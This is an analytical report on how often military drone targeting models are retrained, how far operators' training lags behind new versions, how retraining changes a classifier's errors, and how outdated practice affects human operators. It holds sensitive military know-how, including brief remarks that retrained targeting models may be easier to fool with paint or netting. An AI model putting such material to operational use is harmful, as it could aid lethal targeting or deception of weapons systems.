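That week covers only data collection. The time between Zvook's updates also depends on how often Russia introduces something that sounds new, so it could be a fortnight or half a year. Because the upgrade is remote, every post can recognise the new drone soon after the engineers finish. A school that trains Zvook's users would have to update its own copy of the model just as quickly to keep up.

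Other accounts describe retraining as fast but give no figures. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because developers can retrain them quickly. The companies also build separate models for particular drones or types of footage. This probably makes each update faster, but it gives a training centre more models to follow.

In *Smart weapons*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counts more than 70 systems that use AI and computer vision to strike targets. Developers can train on 5 million labelled frames, and the ministry constantly adds more. If 70 such systems each had only four new versions a year, a training centre that covered all of them would have to install 280 versions a year, or more than five a week.

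The supply of new data is growing. Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). Troops upload video of the strikes to DELTA, the country's battlefield management system, and specialists check the footage. More footage lets developers retrain more often, but these figures don't show that they do. Developers still have to label the footage, and a thousand clips of the same truck on the same road may improve a model very little.

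More developers can now use the data as well. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI to Give Allies a Military Edge* explains that they send their training code to a secure government platform and train their models there, but cannot copy the footage. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to the Avengers Labs platform, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026). A British company could therefore train a model on recent Ukrainian footage while British operators practised on a device built around an older model.

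Claims from before 2026 need some caution because the technology was less widespread then. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI-equipped drones at scale. According to its sources, one Ukrainian manufacturer said machine vision on front-line drones was still "raw". The ministry's later figures suggest that use has grown considerably since then, but they don't show how often anyone retrains the models.

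### The 30-day rule of January 2026

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, instructed its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. The ability to deploy models this quickly is to be a primary criterion when the department buys models in future.

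The 30-day target covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which commercial companies sell to many customers. It does not cover target classifiers as such. Developers typically train a targeting model on military footage and deliver it to a military customer, so there is no public release from which to count the 30 days. The target could indirectly affect a targeting system built around a commercial model.

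Under the memorandum's broader provisions, a "Barrier Removal Board" is to meet monthly and can waive requirements that are not set by law. Officials must remove obstacles to rapid fielding in areas including testing, certification and contracting. The memorandum also calls for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt" and orders officials to track how quickly seven leading projects deploy their systems.

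The memorandum sets no deadline for adding a new model to training devices or teaching operators about it. If targeting models reach the field more often while training stays on its old schedule, operators will fall further behind.

### Calculating the average lag

A short formula gives a rough idea of how far. It needs four intervals, all measured in weeks:

- T is the time between releases of the targeting model.
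- L is the time engineers need to prepare a released model for the training device.
- B is the time between updates of the training device.
- S is the time between an operator's training sessions.

If training sessions are S weeks apart, then on a random working day the operator's last session was between zero and S weeks ago, or S/2 weeks ago on average.

On the day of that session, the training device had gone an average of B/2 weeks since its own last update. The model in that update was the newest one available L weeks earlier, when the engineers began preparing it. Adding these together, the operator's practised version was the newest one L + B/2 + S/2 weeks ago. Developers have released another version every T weeks since then, so the average version lag is approximately:

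**(L + B/2 + S/2) / T**

Suppose developers release a model every two weeks. Engineers need 26 weeks to prepare one for the training device, technicians update the device once a year, and operators practise once a quarter. On average, the version operators last practised on is then 26 + 26 + 6.5 = 58.5 weeks out of date, which is the preparation time plus half the update interval and half the practice interval. That is a lag of about 29 versions.

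These numbers are illustrative, and 26 weeks of preparation would be quick for an aircraft simulator. The table shows the effect of changing the intervals while T stays at two weeks.

| Training arrangement | L | B | S | Average age in weeks | Average lag in versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly device updates, quarterly sessions | 26 | 52 | 13 | 58.5 | 29.25 |
| Yearly device updates, sessions every four weeks | 26 | 52 | 4 | 54 | 27 |
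| Fortnightly device updates, quarterly sessions | 0.5 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Instant device updates, quarterly sessions | 0 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 | 3.25 |
| Fortnightly device updates, sessions every four weeks | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.75 |

More frequent sessions hardly help when the training device is updated slowly, because operators mostly practise more often on the same old model. Those who return every four weeks instead of every 13 spend roughly three times as much time in training, but their lag falls only from 29 versions to 27.

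Updating the device every fortnight, with half a week of preparation, reduces the lag to four versions. Faster updates would help little beyond that. Even if every new model reached the device instantly, the lag would be 3.25 versions, because operators would still go 13 weeks between sessions. More frequent training helps more at this point, bringing the lag below two versions.

Long sessions would make that expensive, but a session on a model update might not need to be long. CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators learn to use drones with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, but it doesn't say how often they return for a refresher. If they never do, S has no upper limit, and they will fall further behind with every release, even if their initial course was excellent.

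In the earlier example, the model is retrained monthly and the chain of simulator work takes 18 months. If technicians also update the device yearly and operators train quarterly, the average operator is (18 + 6 + 1.5) / 1 = 25.5 versions behind.

### Where the average misleads

The formula gives an average, and individual operators can be far from it. When the average lag is 29 versions, two operators on the same shift may be about 13 and 45 versions behind. The first trained this morning on a device that technicians updated yesterday, and the second last trained 13 weeks ago, just before the yearly update.

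It also assumes that the schedules are steady and independent. A training manager can reduce the average lag by coordinating them, without changing the devices or the hours of training. If one of the four quarterly sessions always comes immediately after the yearly device update, the average lag falls from 29 versions to 26, but it rises to between 32 and 33 if that session always comes immediately before the update.

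Bursts of retraining are a bigger problem, because they tend to come when operators most need to know the model. If developers retrain a model six times in its first week at a new site and then leave it alone for the rest of the year, the yearly average is one release about every nine weeks. An operator who trained the day before the deployment would be six versions behind by the end of the first week, while the lag estimated from the yearly average would be about a tenth of a version.

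Experience on the job can partly make up for missed training. An analyst who watches drone video every day sees each new version in use and may notice that the boxes have changed, even if the version they trained on is a year old. The formula applies better to people who go long periods without using the system, such as reservists and crews between deployments.

The number of versions an operator is behind also depends on what the developers choose to call a release. If they split each fortnightly update into two weekly ones, the lag in the first case doubles from 29 versions to 58, although the practised version is still 58.5 weeks old and the new data are the same. The age of the practised version is therefore worth recording along with the number of releases since.

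Neither number measures how much the model's behavior has changed. A release that adds a few hundred training pictures of a rare vehicle may change almost nothing that a particular operator sees, while one that follows a switch to a new camera may change results all over the screen. Changes can also cancel out. If one version stops finding guns beside hedges and a version three releases later finds them again, an operator who missed both releases would still have the right habits.

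Holm was six versions behind, and the results had changed for four of the five objects in her video that morning. Another operator could be 29 versions behind and still see the same boxes on nearly every object. Telling these cases apart requires running the old and new versions on the same images and comparing the results one by one.

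## What changes in a classifier's behaviour when it is retrained

Two versions of a model often disagree on more images than their accuracy scores suggest. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers with the same design and the same training photographs, from the public ImageNet collection. Each classified 78.3 per cent of the test set correctly, but their results differed on 10.4 per cent of the test set. If those differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would correct 5.2 per cent of the results and spoil another 5.2 per cent, without changing the accuracy score.

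### Why equally accurate versions make different mistakes

Those two classifiers differed only in their random starting weights. Many different sets of weights fit the training images about equally well, and the starting weights influence which set training reaches. The resulting models mostly agree on easy images but can disagree on hard ones.

Even simple models behave this way. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained pairs of basic statistical models on the same credit records, changing only the random numbers. Both models in a pair averaged 70.5 per cent accuracy, but the second got wrong 5.5 per cent of the cases that the first got right. These cases varied from pair to pair, and over many pairs about 800 of the 1,973 test cases were affected at least once. A developer could therefore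 identify a pool of doubtful cases in advance, but could not predict which of them the model would start getting wrong after a particular retraining.

New data brings further changes, especially if some of the labels are wrong. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues retrained a model that reads printed characters on five times as much data, after swapping a quarter of the labels on a few lookalike characters, such as the letter "o" and the digit "0". Overall accuracy rose from 64 to 77 per cent, but accuracy on the digit "0" fell from 89 to 10 per cent. Accuracy on the capital "Z" also fell, from 79 to 21 per cent, although they had not mislabelled any Zs. A targeting model might fail similarly if labellers confused two kinds of armoured vehicle.

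Adding correctly labelled data can also change results by altering the balance between classes. Suppose the visible features of a half-hidden truck are twice as common among the military trucks in the training set as among the civilian ones. If the set has equal numbers of each, a well-fitted model gives "military truck" a score of 0.67, and a display with a threshold of 0.60 draws a box around the truck. If developers add pictures until civilian trucks outnumber military ones two to one, the score for the same truck drops to 0.50 and the box disappears. Brower-Sinning notes that automated retraining treats new data just like the original data, so a shift of this kind could easily go unnoticed.

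Retraining can also overwrite what a model learned earlier if developers start from the existing weights and train only on new pictures. *Incremental Learning of Object Detectors without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2017) describes a detector that could no longer find people after its developers trained it to find horses, using only pictures labelled for horses.

Detectors are particularly prone to forgetting because a picture can contain objects that nobody has labelled. *Modeling Missing Annotations for Incremental Learning in Object Detection* (2022) explains that training treats these objects as background. For example, if a new batch of pictures contains tanks but labellers mark only the rocket launchers, training lowers the model's scores for tanks.

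Keeping the old pictures in the training set prevents the worst forgetting, but a retrained classifier still gets some pictures wrong that the previous version got right. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training photographs in every category, the error rate fell from 28.58 to 23.65 per cent, but 3.98 per cent of the test photographs went from right to wrong.

### Measuring the change

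A case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong is a negative flip. The reverse is a positive flip. The negative flip rate (NFR) is a share of all test cases:

**NFR = cases that went from right to wrong / all test cases**

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, instead start from the cases that the old version got right. Their compatibility score, C, is the share of those cases that the new version also gets right:

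**C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right**

If A is the old version's accuracy, the two measures are related as follows:

**NFR = A × (1 − C)**

Suppose developers run both versions on 1,000 images. The old version classifies 900 correctly, the new one classifies 930 correctly, and 864 of those images are ones that both classify correctly.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
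|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new version is right on 864 of the 900 images that the old version got right, so compatibility is 0.96. It gets the other 36 wrong, which makes the negative flip rate 36/1,000, or 3.6 per cent (0.90 × 0.04). It also corrects 66 of the old version's mistakes, so 102 outcomes have changed, while accuracy has risen by three percentage points. More than 102 labels on the screen may have changed, because the two versions may give different wrong labels to some of the 34 images they both get wrong.

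The accuracy scores alone would not show any of this. With 900 and 930 correct answers, the number of negative flips could be anything from 0 to 70. If the two versions made their mistakes independently, it would be about 63.

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides negative flips by the new version's errors instead. In the example this gives 36/70, or 51 per cent. This may be the most useful figure for an operator who practised on the old version, because about half of the mistakes they now face are on images that the old version classified correctly.

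Published negative flip rates are not always comparable. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term for 1 − C, which would be 4 per cent here instead of 3.6. The difference is larger when the old model is weak. If the old model got only half the cases right, their rate would be double the usual one.

Of the five objects Sergeant Holm saw in one morning, versions 1 and 7 each classified three correctly, but the tank in the open was the only one both got right. Version 7 misclassified the other two objects that version 1 had got right, so compatibility was one in three and the negative flip rate was two in five.

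These measures can miss some of a detector's errors. A classifier gives each test photograph one label, but a detector can put a false box on any patch of empty ground. Counting flips only on labelled vehicles catches new misses but not new false alarms, so testers would need to count false alarms separately, for example per hour of video.

An overall figure can also hide a concentrated loss. In the example, all 36 negative flips might be towed guns. Per-class accuracy doesn't always reveal the problem, because the affected cases may be scattered across classes. When Srivastava and colleagues corrupted the labels on reviews of comedy films, some retrained models became more accurate on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on comedies. Somebody has to look at the flipped cases to spot such a pattern.

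### How the changes appear to an operator

The most visible change is to the labels. Developers might merge cars and minivans into "civilian vehicle", which would raise measured accuracy simply because confusing the two would no longer count as an error. They might also add a class, which can affect how the classifier handles existing ones. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) doubled the number of ImageNet categories from 500 to 1,000. With ordinary retraining, 9.15 per cent of the test photographs from the original categories went from right to wrong. They attribute this to a narrower margin between the right category's score and the runner-up's, which lets a small shift change the result. In a smaller test, adding dogs interfered with the recognition of cats.

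Some newer detectors search for whatever labels a user types in, so their results can change without any retraining. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested several on images of people under trees. Adding "clothes" to a search for "person" made one detector, GroundingDINO, lose 29 per cent of the people it had previously found. With the full list of categories it lost 90 per cent, though further training on the task reduced that to 14 per cent. Another detector, OWLv2, lost nobody. An operator could therefore find that a detector misses people it used to find because a colleague edited the label list.

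Changing the display threshold also changes which boxes appear, even if the weights stay the same. Version 7 gave the towed gun beside the hedge a score of 0.54. If Holm's unit had lowered the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 when it installed version 7, the gun would have kept its box, but there would have been more false alarms.

Changes in the meaning of a confidence score are harder to notice. A classifier might label each vehicle as military or civilian and show its confidence score for that label. With the old version, 80 per cent of the labels scored at 0.80 are correct, so operators learn to expect four out of five labels with that score to be right.

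Suppose retraining doubles the raw scores that the software converts into confidence, as longer training can roughly do. The top label stays the same in every case, so accuracy is unchanged and compatibility is 1. But doubling the raw scores squares the odds, so a label that used to score 0.80, or four to one, now scores 0.94, or sixteen to one. Labels that now score 0.80 used to score 0.67, and only two in three of them are correct. Out of 200 labels scored at 0.80, the operator should now expect about 67 mistakes instead of 40. Neither the negative flip rate nor compatibility would change, so to detect the problem developers would have to group the new version's results by score and check how often each group was right.

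Marking uncertain cases on the display could make new misses and false alarms easier to manage, but it would probably overlook some of them and mark many other cases too. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many other cases. Srivastava and colleagues also found some flips among cases to which one version had given high confidence.

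Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips in language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, ranking cases by the new model's lack of confidence put a flipped case above an unflipped one 82 to 85 per cent of the time among questions that the old model had answered correctly. In real use nobody knows which questions those are. Across all questions the figure fell to between 59 and 63 per cent, and guessing would give 50. They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of cases back to the old model. Only one of the three updates they discuss in detail showed a clear net gain, because the old model also undid some of the new model's corrections.

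Retraining can also make a classifier easier to fool, and tests on ordinary images will not show this. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes inputs that the new version still classifies correctly, but misclassifies after slight, deliberate changes that would not have fooled the old version. A retrained targeting model might recognise every tank in the test set and still be easier to deceive with paint or netting.

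### Penalising new mistakes

Ordinary retraining takes no account of which cases the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a term that does. Training normally minimises a loss, L, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low score. Their method minimises this instead:

**L_c = L + λ × D**

The dissonance, D, equals the new version's loss on examples that the old version got right and zero on all others. The developer chooses λ. If λ is 2, the new version's loss on a picture that the old version got right counts three times as much as its loss on one that the old version got wrong.

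The researchers used three datasets to predict whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would default, and patients would die in hospital. To measure the effect of ordinary retraining, they first trained two types of model on each dataset, once with 200 examples and once with 5,000. In the table, performance is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as a borrower who defaulted, higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

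| Dataset | Model type | Performance, old to new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Hospital deaths | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Hospital deaths | Neural network | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

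Every new model performed better than the old one but got wrong at least 24 per cent of the cases the old model had got right. A 25-fold increase in data is a much bigger change than a typical fortnightly release, which would probably cause fewer of these errors.

The researchers then raised λ in steps and plotted performance against compatibility. The curves were fairly flat over roughly their first half, so developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance. Further gains reduced performance more sharply. They also tried making the new model imitate the old one's scores, which worked less well because the old model was weaker and its confidence less reliable. In another experiment in the same work, an incompatible update made people's results worse even though the model had improved.

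The penalty worked less well on large image classifiers. Yan and colleagues tested essentially the same idea as a baseline. When they trained a network twice on ImageNet, the penalty reduced negative flips only from 6.44 to 5.72 per cent of test photographs. On a collection of wildlife photographs, it increased them from 7.77 to 11.07 per cent. They found it hard to give the penalty enough weight to matter without making the network memorise its training pictures.

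The paper's own method, focal distillation, trains the new version to reproduce the old version's raw scores, with six times as much weight on pictures that the old version got right. Raw scores carry more information than a label because they also show how highly the old version scored each wrong answer. On ImageNet, this method cut negative flips to 2.35 per cent, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent.

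### Later methods

Focal distillation was much less effective when the number of categories doubled, reducing negative flips only from 8.05 to 7.07 per cent. Ricci and colleagues designed a method for this case. They add a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories during training and remove it afterwards. With the bonus, the model needs less evidence to recognise the new categories and has to learn to separate the old ones more firmly. They also train the model to match both the old version and an ordinarily retrained one, so that it doesn't become worse at recognising the new categories.

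*ELODI* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reduces the disagreement between versions that comes from randomness in training. It trains eight copies of a model from different random starts, averages their raw scores, and trains a single model to match the average. Averaging cancels out much of the random variation, so two versions made this way disagree less, even though neither is trained to match the other. Training takes more computation, but the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

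In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) describe a method that needs less computation. They mix the old and new versions' weights into a single model, and report that this reduces negative flips while keeping the gain in accuracy.

The table compares ordinary retraining with some of these methods. All figures are percentages of test images. When an update adds categories, negative flips are a percentage of the images in the old categories only, while overall error covers all categories.

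| Work and update | Negative flips, ordinary | Negative flips, with method | Overall error, ordinary | Overall error, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues: same data, new random start | 6.44 | 2.35 | 30.29 | 30.47 |
| Yan and colleagues: larger network, twice the data | 3.56 | 2.34 | 23.81 | 28.56 |
| Zhao and colleagues: larger network, same data | 4.30 | 2.11 | 24.66 | 23.10 |
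| Ricci and colleagues: twice the categories | 9.15 | 6.09 | 32.88 | 32.76 |
| Ricci and colleagues: twice the categories, newer type of network | 7.08 | 3.26 | 19.60 | 19.51 |

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that give one label to a whole photograph. A related remedy for detectors, proposed in the 2017 work on forgetting, keeps a frozen copy of the old detector and penalises the new one when its responses on the old classes differ from the copy's. No negative flip rate for a military targeting model appears to be public.

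Researchers now apply the same measures to language models. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in updates within several model families, and more of them when the performance gain was small. If targeting models behave similarly, frequent minor releases could disrupt operators' habits while bringing little improvement. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) trains an image-and-text model to decline questions it cannot answer, while limiting the negative flip rate.

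### What compatible retraining leaves unsolved

These penalties usually compare a new version with the one immediately before it, but an operator may have practised on a much older one. Suppose version 1 detects guns beside hedges and version 2 misses them. If developers train version 3 against version 2, the penalty does nothing to encourage version 3 to detect those guns, because version 2 already missed them. Holm, who practised on version 1, still expects to see boxes around them.

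Small losses can therefore accumulate over several releases. If each of six releases lost 4 per cent of version 1's surviving correct answers and restored none, version 7's compatibility with version 1 would be 0.96 to the sixth power, or about 0.78. Real releases would restore some of the lost answers, so developers need to measure compatibility directly against the version trainees practised with.

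Zhao and colleagues tested a chain of three versions. With ordinary training, negative flip rates between pairs of versions ranged from 3.92 to 4.41 per cent, and their averaging method reduced them to 2.04 to 2.25 per cent. They also tried focal distillation against the previous version, the earliest version or all earlier versions, but each left at least one pair with a rate of about 3 per cent or more. Averaging seems better suited to a force whose operators have practised on many versions, but it works best if the developers have used it from the start.

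Developers could also try to keep a model's behaviour consistent on the cases a particular operator knows. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, gave extra weight to examples from one user's history. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20 per cent on average. The trade-off improved by more than 300 per cent for one user and became slightly worse for a few others. A separate targeting model for every operator would be impractical, but developers might weight examples in a similar way for a unit that watches only coastlines or only roads.

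Protecting old answers can slow the corrections that prompted the retraining. Suppose the old version recognised tanks in the open but missed those under nets, and the new release is meant to fix this. With λ at 2, each picture of an open tank counts three times as much as a picture of a netted one.

In the second row of the table, focal distillation would prevent about 122 negative flips on 10,000 images but leave the new version with about 475 more errors overall. In a similar test by Zhao and colleagues, focal distillation raised the error rate even more, from 24.66 to 33.06 per cent. Their own method lowered it to 23.15 per cent, so negative flips can be reduced without increasing overall errors, at least on ImageNet.

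The penalty also does not repair bad data. Srivastava and colleagues applied it to a classifier whose new training set had mixed-up labels for cars and trucks. Both accuracy and compatibility improved, but accuracy on cars and trucks stayed below the level that clean labels would have allowed.

Even an update with no negative flips would leave some of an operator's habits out of date. If version 7 had kept all of version 1's correct answers and also learned to find tanks under nets, Holm would not miss the gun beside the hedge, but her habits about nets and field edges would still be out of date.

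## What practice on an old version does to an operator

After a retraining, some of Sergeant Holm's habits about nets, hedges and field edges no longer fit the model. How much this matters depends on how firmly people learn a model's mistakes and how quickly they adjust when the mistakes change. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers playing games and taking quizzes. It shows what can happen to an operator but is little help in estimating how often it does.

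### Learning when to check

An operator can use a targeting model well without knowing how it works if they know when it tends to be wrong. They can then check the doubtful boxes and accept the rest. Computer scientists call the division between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. The operator's idea of where that boundary lies is a kind of mental model.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn an error boundary. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to play a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line and the player labels each one as defective or not. A simulated AI assistant called Marvin recommends a label. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer. Accepting a correct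 recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and computing earns nothing.

The game randomly selects which kinds of object count as defective, so nobody can become an expert at spotting defects. Players can earn money only by learning when Marvin is wrong, and they see the result of each choice straight away.

The researchers describe one worker for whom Marvin got every small circle wrong and everything else right. After losing money on a small red circle, she started checking small red circles but went on accepting small blue ones. She lost money on several of those before she began checking them too. She started checking all small circles only after a later mistake on another red one. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. Other players also improved with practice, although the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out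 people who weren't trying. The groups were also small, with 25 workers hired for each version of the game.

Some patterns of mistakes were harder to learn. Players scored lower when Marvin failed on two unrelated kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also tended to score lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible explanations for each mistake.

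The randomness of Marvin's errors made the biggest difference. When Marvin got 85 per cent of one kind of object wrong and all other objects right, players still learned the pattern. When it also got 15 per cent of the other objects wrong, players hardly improved, and the share making the best choice stayed close to half.

A real targeting model probably resembles that last case. It may miss most guns beside hedges but find some, depending on the light and camera angle, and it also makes scattered mistakes elsewhere. An operator might need a long time to learn such a pattern and might never learn it well. Practice on an old version would then do less good than an instructor hopes, but it would also leave fewer firm habits to unlearn.

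### An update halfway through the game

In the paper that introduced the compatibility score, Bansal and colleagues used the same game to test what happens when the model changes. Each player labelled 150 objects. For the first 75, Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time. The researchers then replaced it with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time.

The researchers divided the players into three groups. For the first, Marvin's mistakes still followed the old rule after the update. The second group got a compatible update, meaning the new version made no mistakes that the old one had avoided. For example, if Marvin had been failing on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, which introduced mistakes on objects that Marvin used to get right. The researchers also compared these groups with players who had no update.

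Players with the compatible update did better than those with no update, but players with the incompatible update did worse, even though their version of Marvin was more accurate. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a summary of the work, includes a graph in which the incompatible group's performance falls after the update, then settles again as the players learn the new pattern. The workshop paper doesn't say how many people played, so it is hard to judge how precise the result is.

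The payoffs help explain it. The table shows what a player would earn on average, in cents per 100 objects, with each of three fixed habits. These figures are calculated from the rules of the game, but real players would change their habits as they lost money.

| Player's habit | Before the update | After a compatible update | After an update whose mistakes are all new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |
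| Check only what the old version got wrong | 320 | 320 | 20 |
| Check only what the current version gets wrong | 320 | 340 | 340 |

After a compatible update, a player with old habits loses nothing but misses a small gain. After the incompatible update in the last column, the same player earns less than somebody who accepts every answer Marvin gives, because they waste effort checking 20 objects that Marvin now gets right and accept all 15 of its new mistakes.

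Most updates fall somewhere between these two extremes. Let s be the share of the new version's mistakes that fall on objects the old version got right. Out of 100 objects, the player with old habits accepts 80. Marvin is wrong on 15s of them, which cost 16 cents each, and right on the other 80 − 15s, which earn 4 cents each. The total is:

**Earnings = 4 × (80 − 15s) − 16 × 15s = 320 − 300s**

Operators who keep their old habits earn less than those who accept blindly only when s, the share of the new version's mistakes on images that the old version classified correctly, is above about 0.73. Their earnings then fall below 100 cents per 100 objects. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the share was 51 per cent, so operators with old habits would earn about 166 cents per 100 objects in this game. The habits would have lost almost half their value but would still be better than no knowledge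 of the model.

The break-even point depends on the payoffs and accuracies, but the calculation suggests that out-of-date practice can lose much of its value without becoming worse than no practice.

### Noticing that the model has changed

The players in the incompatible group found out about the change by losing money. An operator who gets no such signal would have to notice the change on the screen, which may be difficult.

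Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify portraits from the American Civil War with the help of facial recognition software. Each person did eight searches, and for each one the software randomly used either a model released in 2017 or one released in 2021. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search. They were right 48.87 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

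The older model returned 378 possible matches per search on average, while the newer one returned about 20 and ranked the correct ones higher. People said the model had changed in 57 per cent of the cases where it had, but also in 62 per cent of the cases where it hadn't. They rated the newer model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using. They could apparently tell good results from bad ones, but not whether the cause was the model or the photograph.

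Most searches used a new photograph, which made comparison harder. An operator watching drone video has the same difficulty because the scene changes from day to day. If Holm sees fewer boxes along hedges this week, there may be fewer guns, or the model may have stopped finding them.

In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, the philosopher Joshua Hatherley (2025) calls this kind of problem "update opacity", meaning that users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. It can also affect people who move between places. In Hatherley's example, a doctor works at two hospitals, each with a separately updated copy of the same diagnostic system. The doctor enters identical details for two patients and gets two different diagnoses. An analyst who moved between regions with different versions of a targeting model could have the same experience, even if nobody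 had retrained either version for months.

### When old practice interferes

Psychologists call the effect of practising one task on the performance of another "transfer". Transfer is positive if the practice helps, and negative if people do worse than they would have done without it. Doing worse than people who had better practice is not enough to count as negative transfer.

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out an influential account of transfer in 1949. In much of the research behind it, people learned to answer each word on a list with a particular second word, and then learned a new list. Osgood combined the findings in a three-dimensional graph. Arnould's entry *transfer and retroaction surface*, in a thesaurus of memory research, describes the graph as relating transfer to the similarity of the stimuli (the words people see) and the similarity of the responses (the answers they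 give).

Practice helps most when the stimulus and the correct response both stay the same. It interferes most when the stimulus stays the same but the correct response becomes the opposite of the old one. If the old and new stimuli have nothing in common, the earlier practice has little effect. A University of Hawaii study, *The effects of meaningful similarity and practice in the transfer of training*, examined the theory's prediction that interference shrinks as the old and new responses become more alike.

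For some objects, a retrained targeting model can produce the worst combination, in which the box, label and scene look as they did in training but the right response has changed from accepting the box to questioning it, or the reverse. For other objects, such as a tank in the open, nothing has changed and the old practice still helps. Whether the old practice helps or hurts overall depends on how many objects fall into each group and how much each mistake matters. Osgood's account is only a rough guide here, because learning when to trust a detector is very different from memorising pairs of words.

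Holm believes boxes on wrecks and doesn't look along hedges, and these two habits lead her to trust the model too much. If she forwards a box that covers a wreck, her unit may waste a munition and give away its position. A false box on a civilian vehicle could lead to the deaths of the people inside. If she misses a gun, it can go on firing at her own side.

Her other two habits lead her to trust the model too little. She may miss a real tank by dismissing boxes at field edges, and searching every net by eye takes time she could spend looking at hedges.

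How cautious an operator should be depends on how harmful these mistakes are relative to each other. In the assembly-line game, a wrong acceptance loses four times what a correct one earns, so accepting is better than computing only when Marvin is more than 80 per cent likely to be right. If a wrongful strike were 99 times as bad as a correct one was good, an operator should act on an unchecked box only when it was more than 99 per cent likely to be right. An outdated habit of distrusting the model would then usually be safer than an outdated habit of trusting it.

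This reasoning holds only if checking takes little effort and there is time for it. A crew defending itself against an incoming drone may have only a few seconds, and ignoring a correct warning could kill them. So instructors can't treat general suspicion of the model as a safe default for every job.

### What studies of simulators have measured

The 1991 audit and the 2020 safety commission both reported that outdated simulators affected training, but neither measured the effect on crews' performance. Researchers who have measured how well simulator training transfers to aircraft are less worried.

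Stewart, Johnson and Howse (2008) reviewed this research for the U.S. Army in *Fidelity Requirements for Army Aviation Training Devices*. They found that flight simulators nearly always produce some positive transfer, even primitive ones and cheap PC-based devices. They write that true negative transfer is rare and appears mainly in laboratory experiments that reverse the response to an unchanged stimulus. Their example is a rule, effective from midnight, that drivers must stop at green lights and go at red ones. They conclude that negative transfer is not a concern with a validated simulator made by a credible company.

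They also found that the way instructors use a simulator matters more than how closely it resembles the aircraft. One trainer, for refuelling B-52 bombers in flight, had a moving platform, a detailed cockpit and, for the early 1980s, very good graphics. Each student flew either five or seven practice sessions. Students who did well in the trainer also did well in the aircraft, but those who did badly stayed bad, and the overall benefit was negligible. The researcher in charge then had students practise until they could hold contact with the tanker for three minutes without an error. With this change and the same device, copilots training to become aircraft commanders needed 40 per cent fewer flights to become proficient.

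When simulators at an Air Force base were down for maintenance, some helicopter crews had to train entirely in the aircraft. Those crews needed 50 to 60 flying hours to qualify for combat, compared with 20 for crews who had used the simulators. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but the gap is large. An armed force that withdrew its simulators every time they fell behind the aircraft could easily do more harm than good.

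These findings are a good reason to doubt that every mismatch is dangerous. They are weaker evidence about targeting models, because most of the research concerns realism, such as picture quality or whether the cockpit moves. Poor graphics leave out some of what the pilot will see. Training with an old targeting model is much closer to the reversed traffic lights, because the device gives a complete and convincing picture but some of its lessons are wrong.

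The evidence is also limited. Stewart and colleagues cite an earlier review that found only seven usable experiments on transfer from helicopter simulators. Their reassurance is about validated simulators, and a device validated against version 1 of a targeting model has not been compared with version 7.

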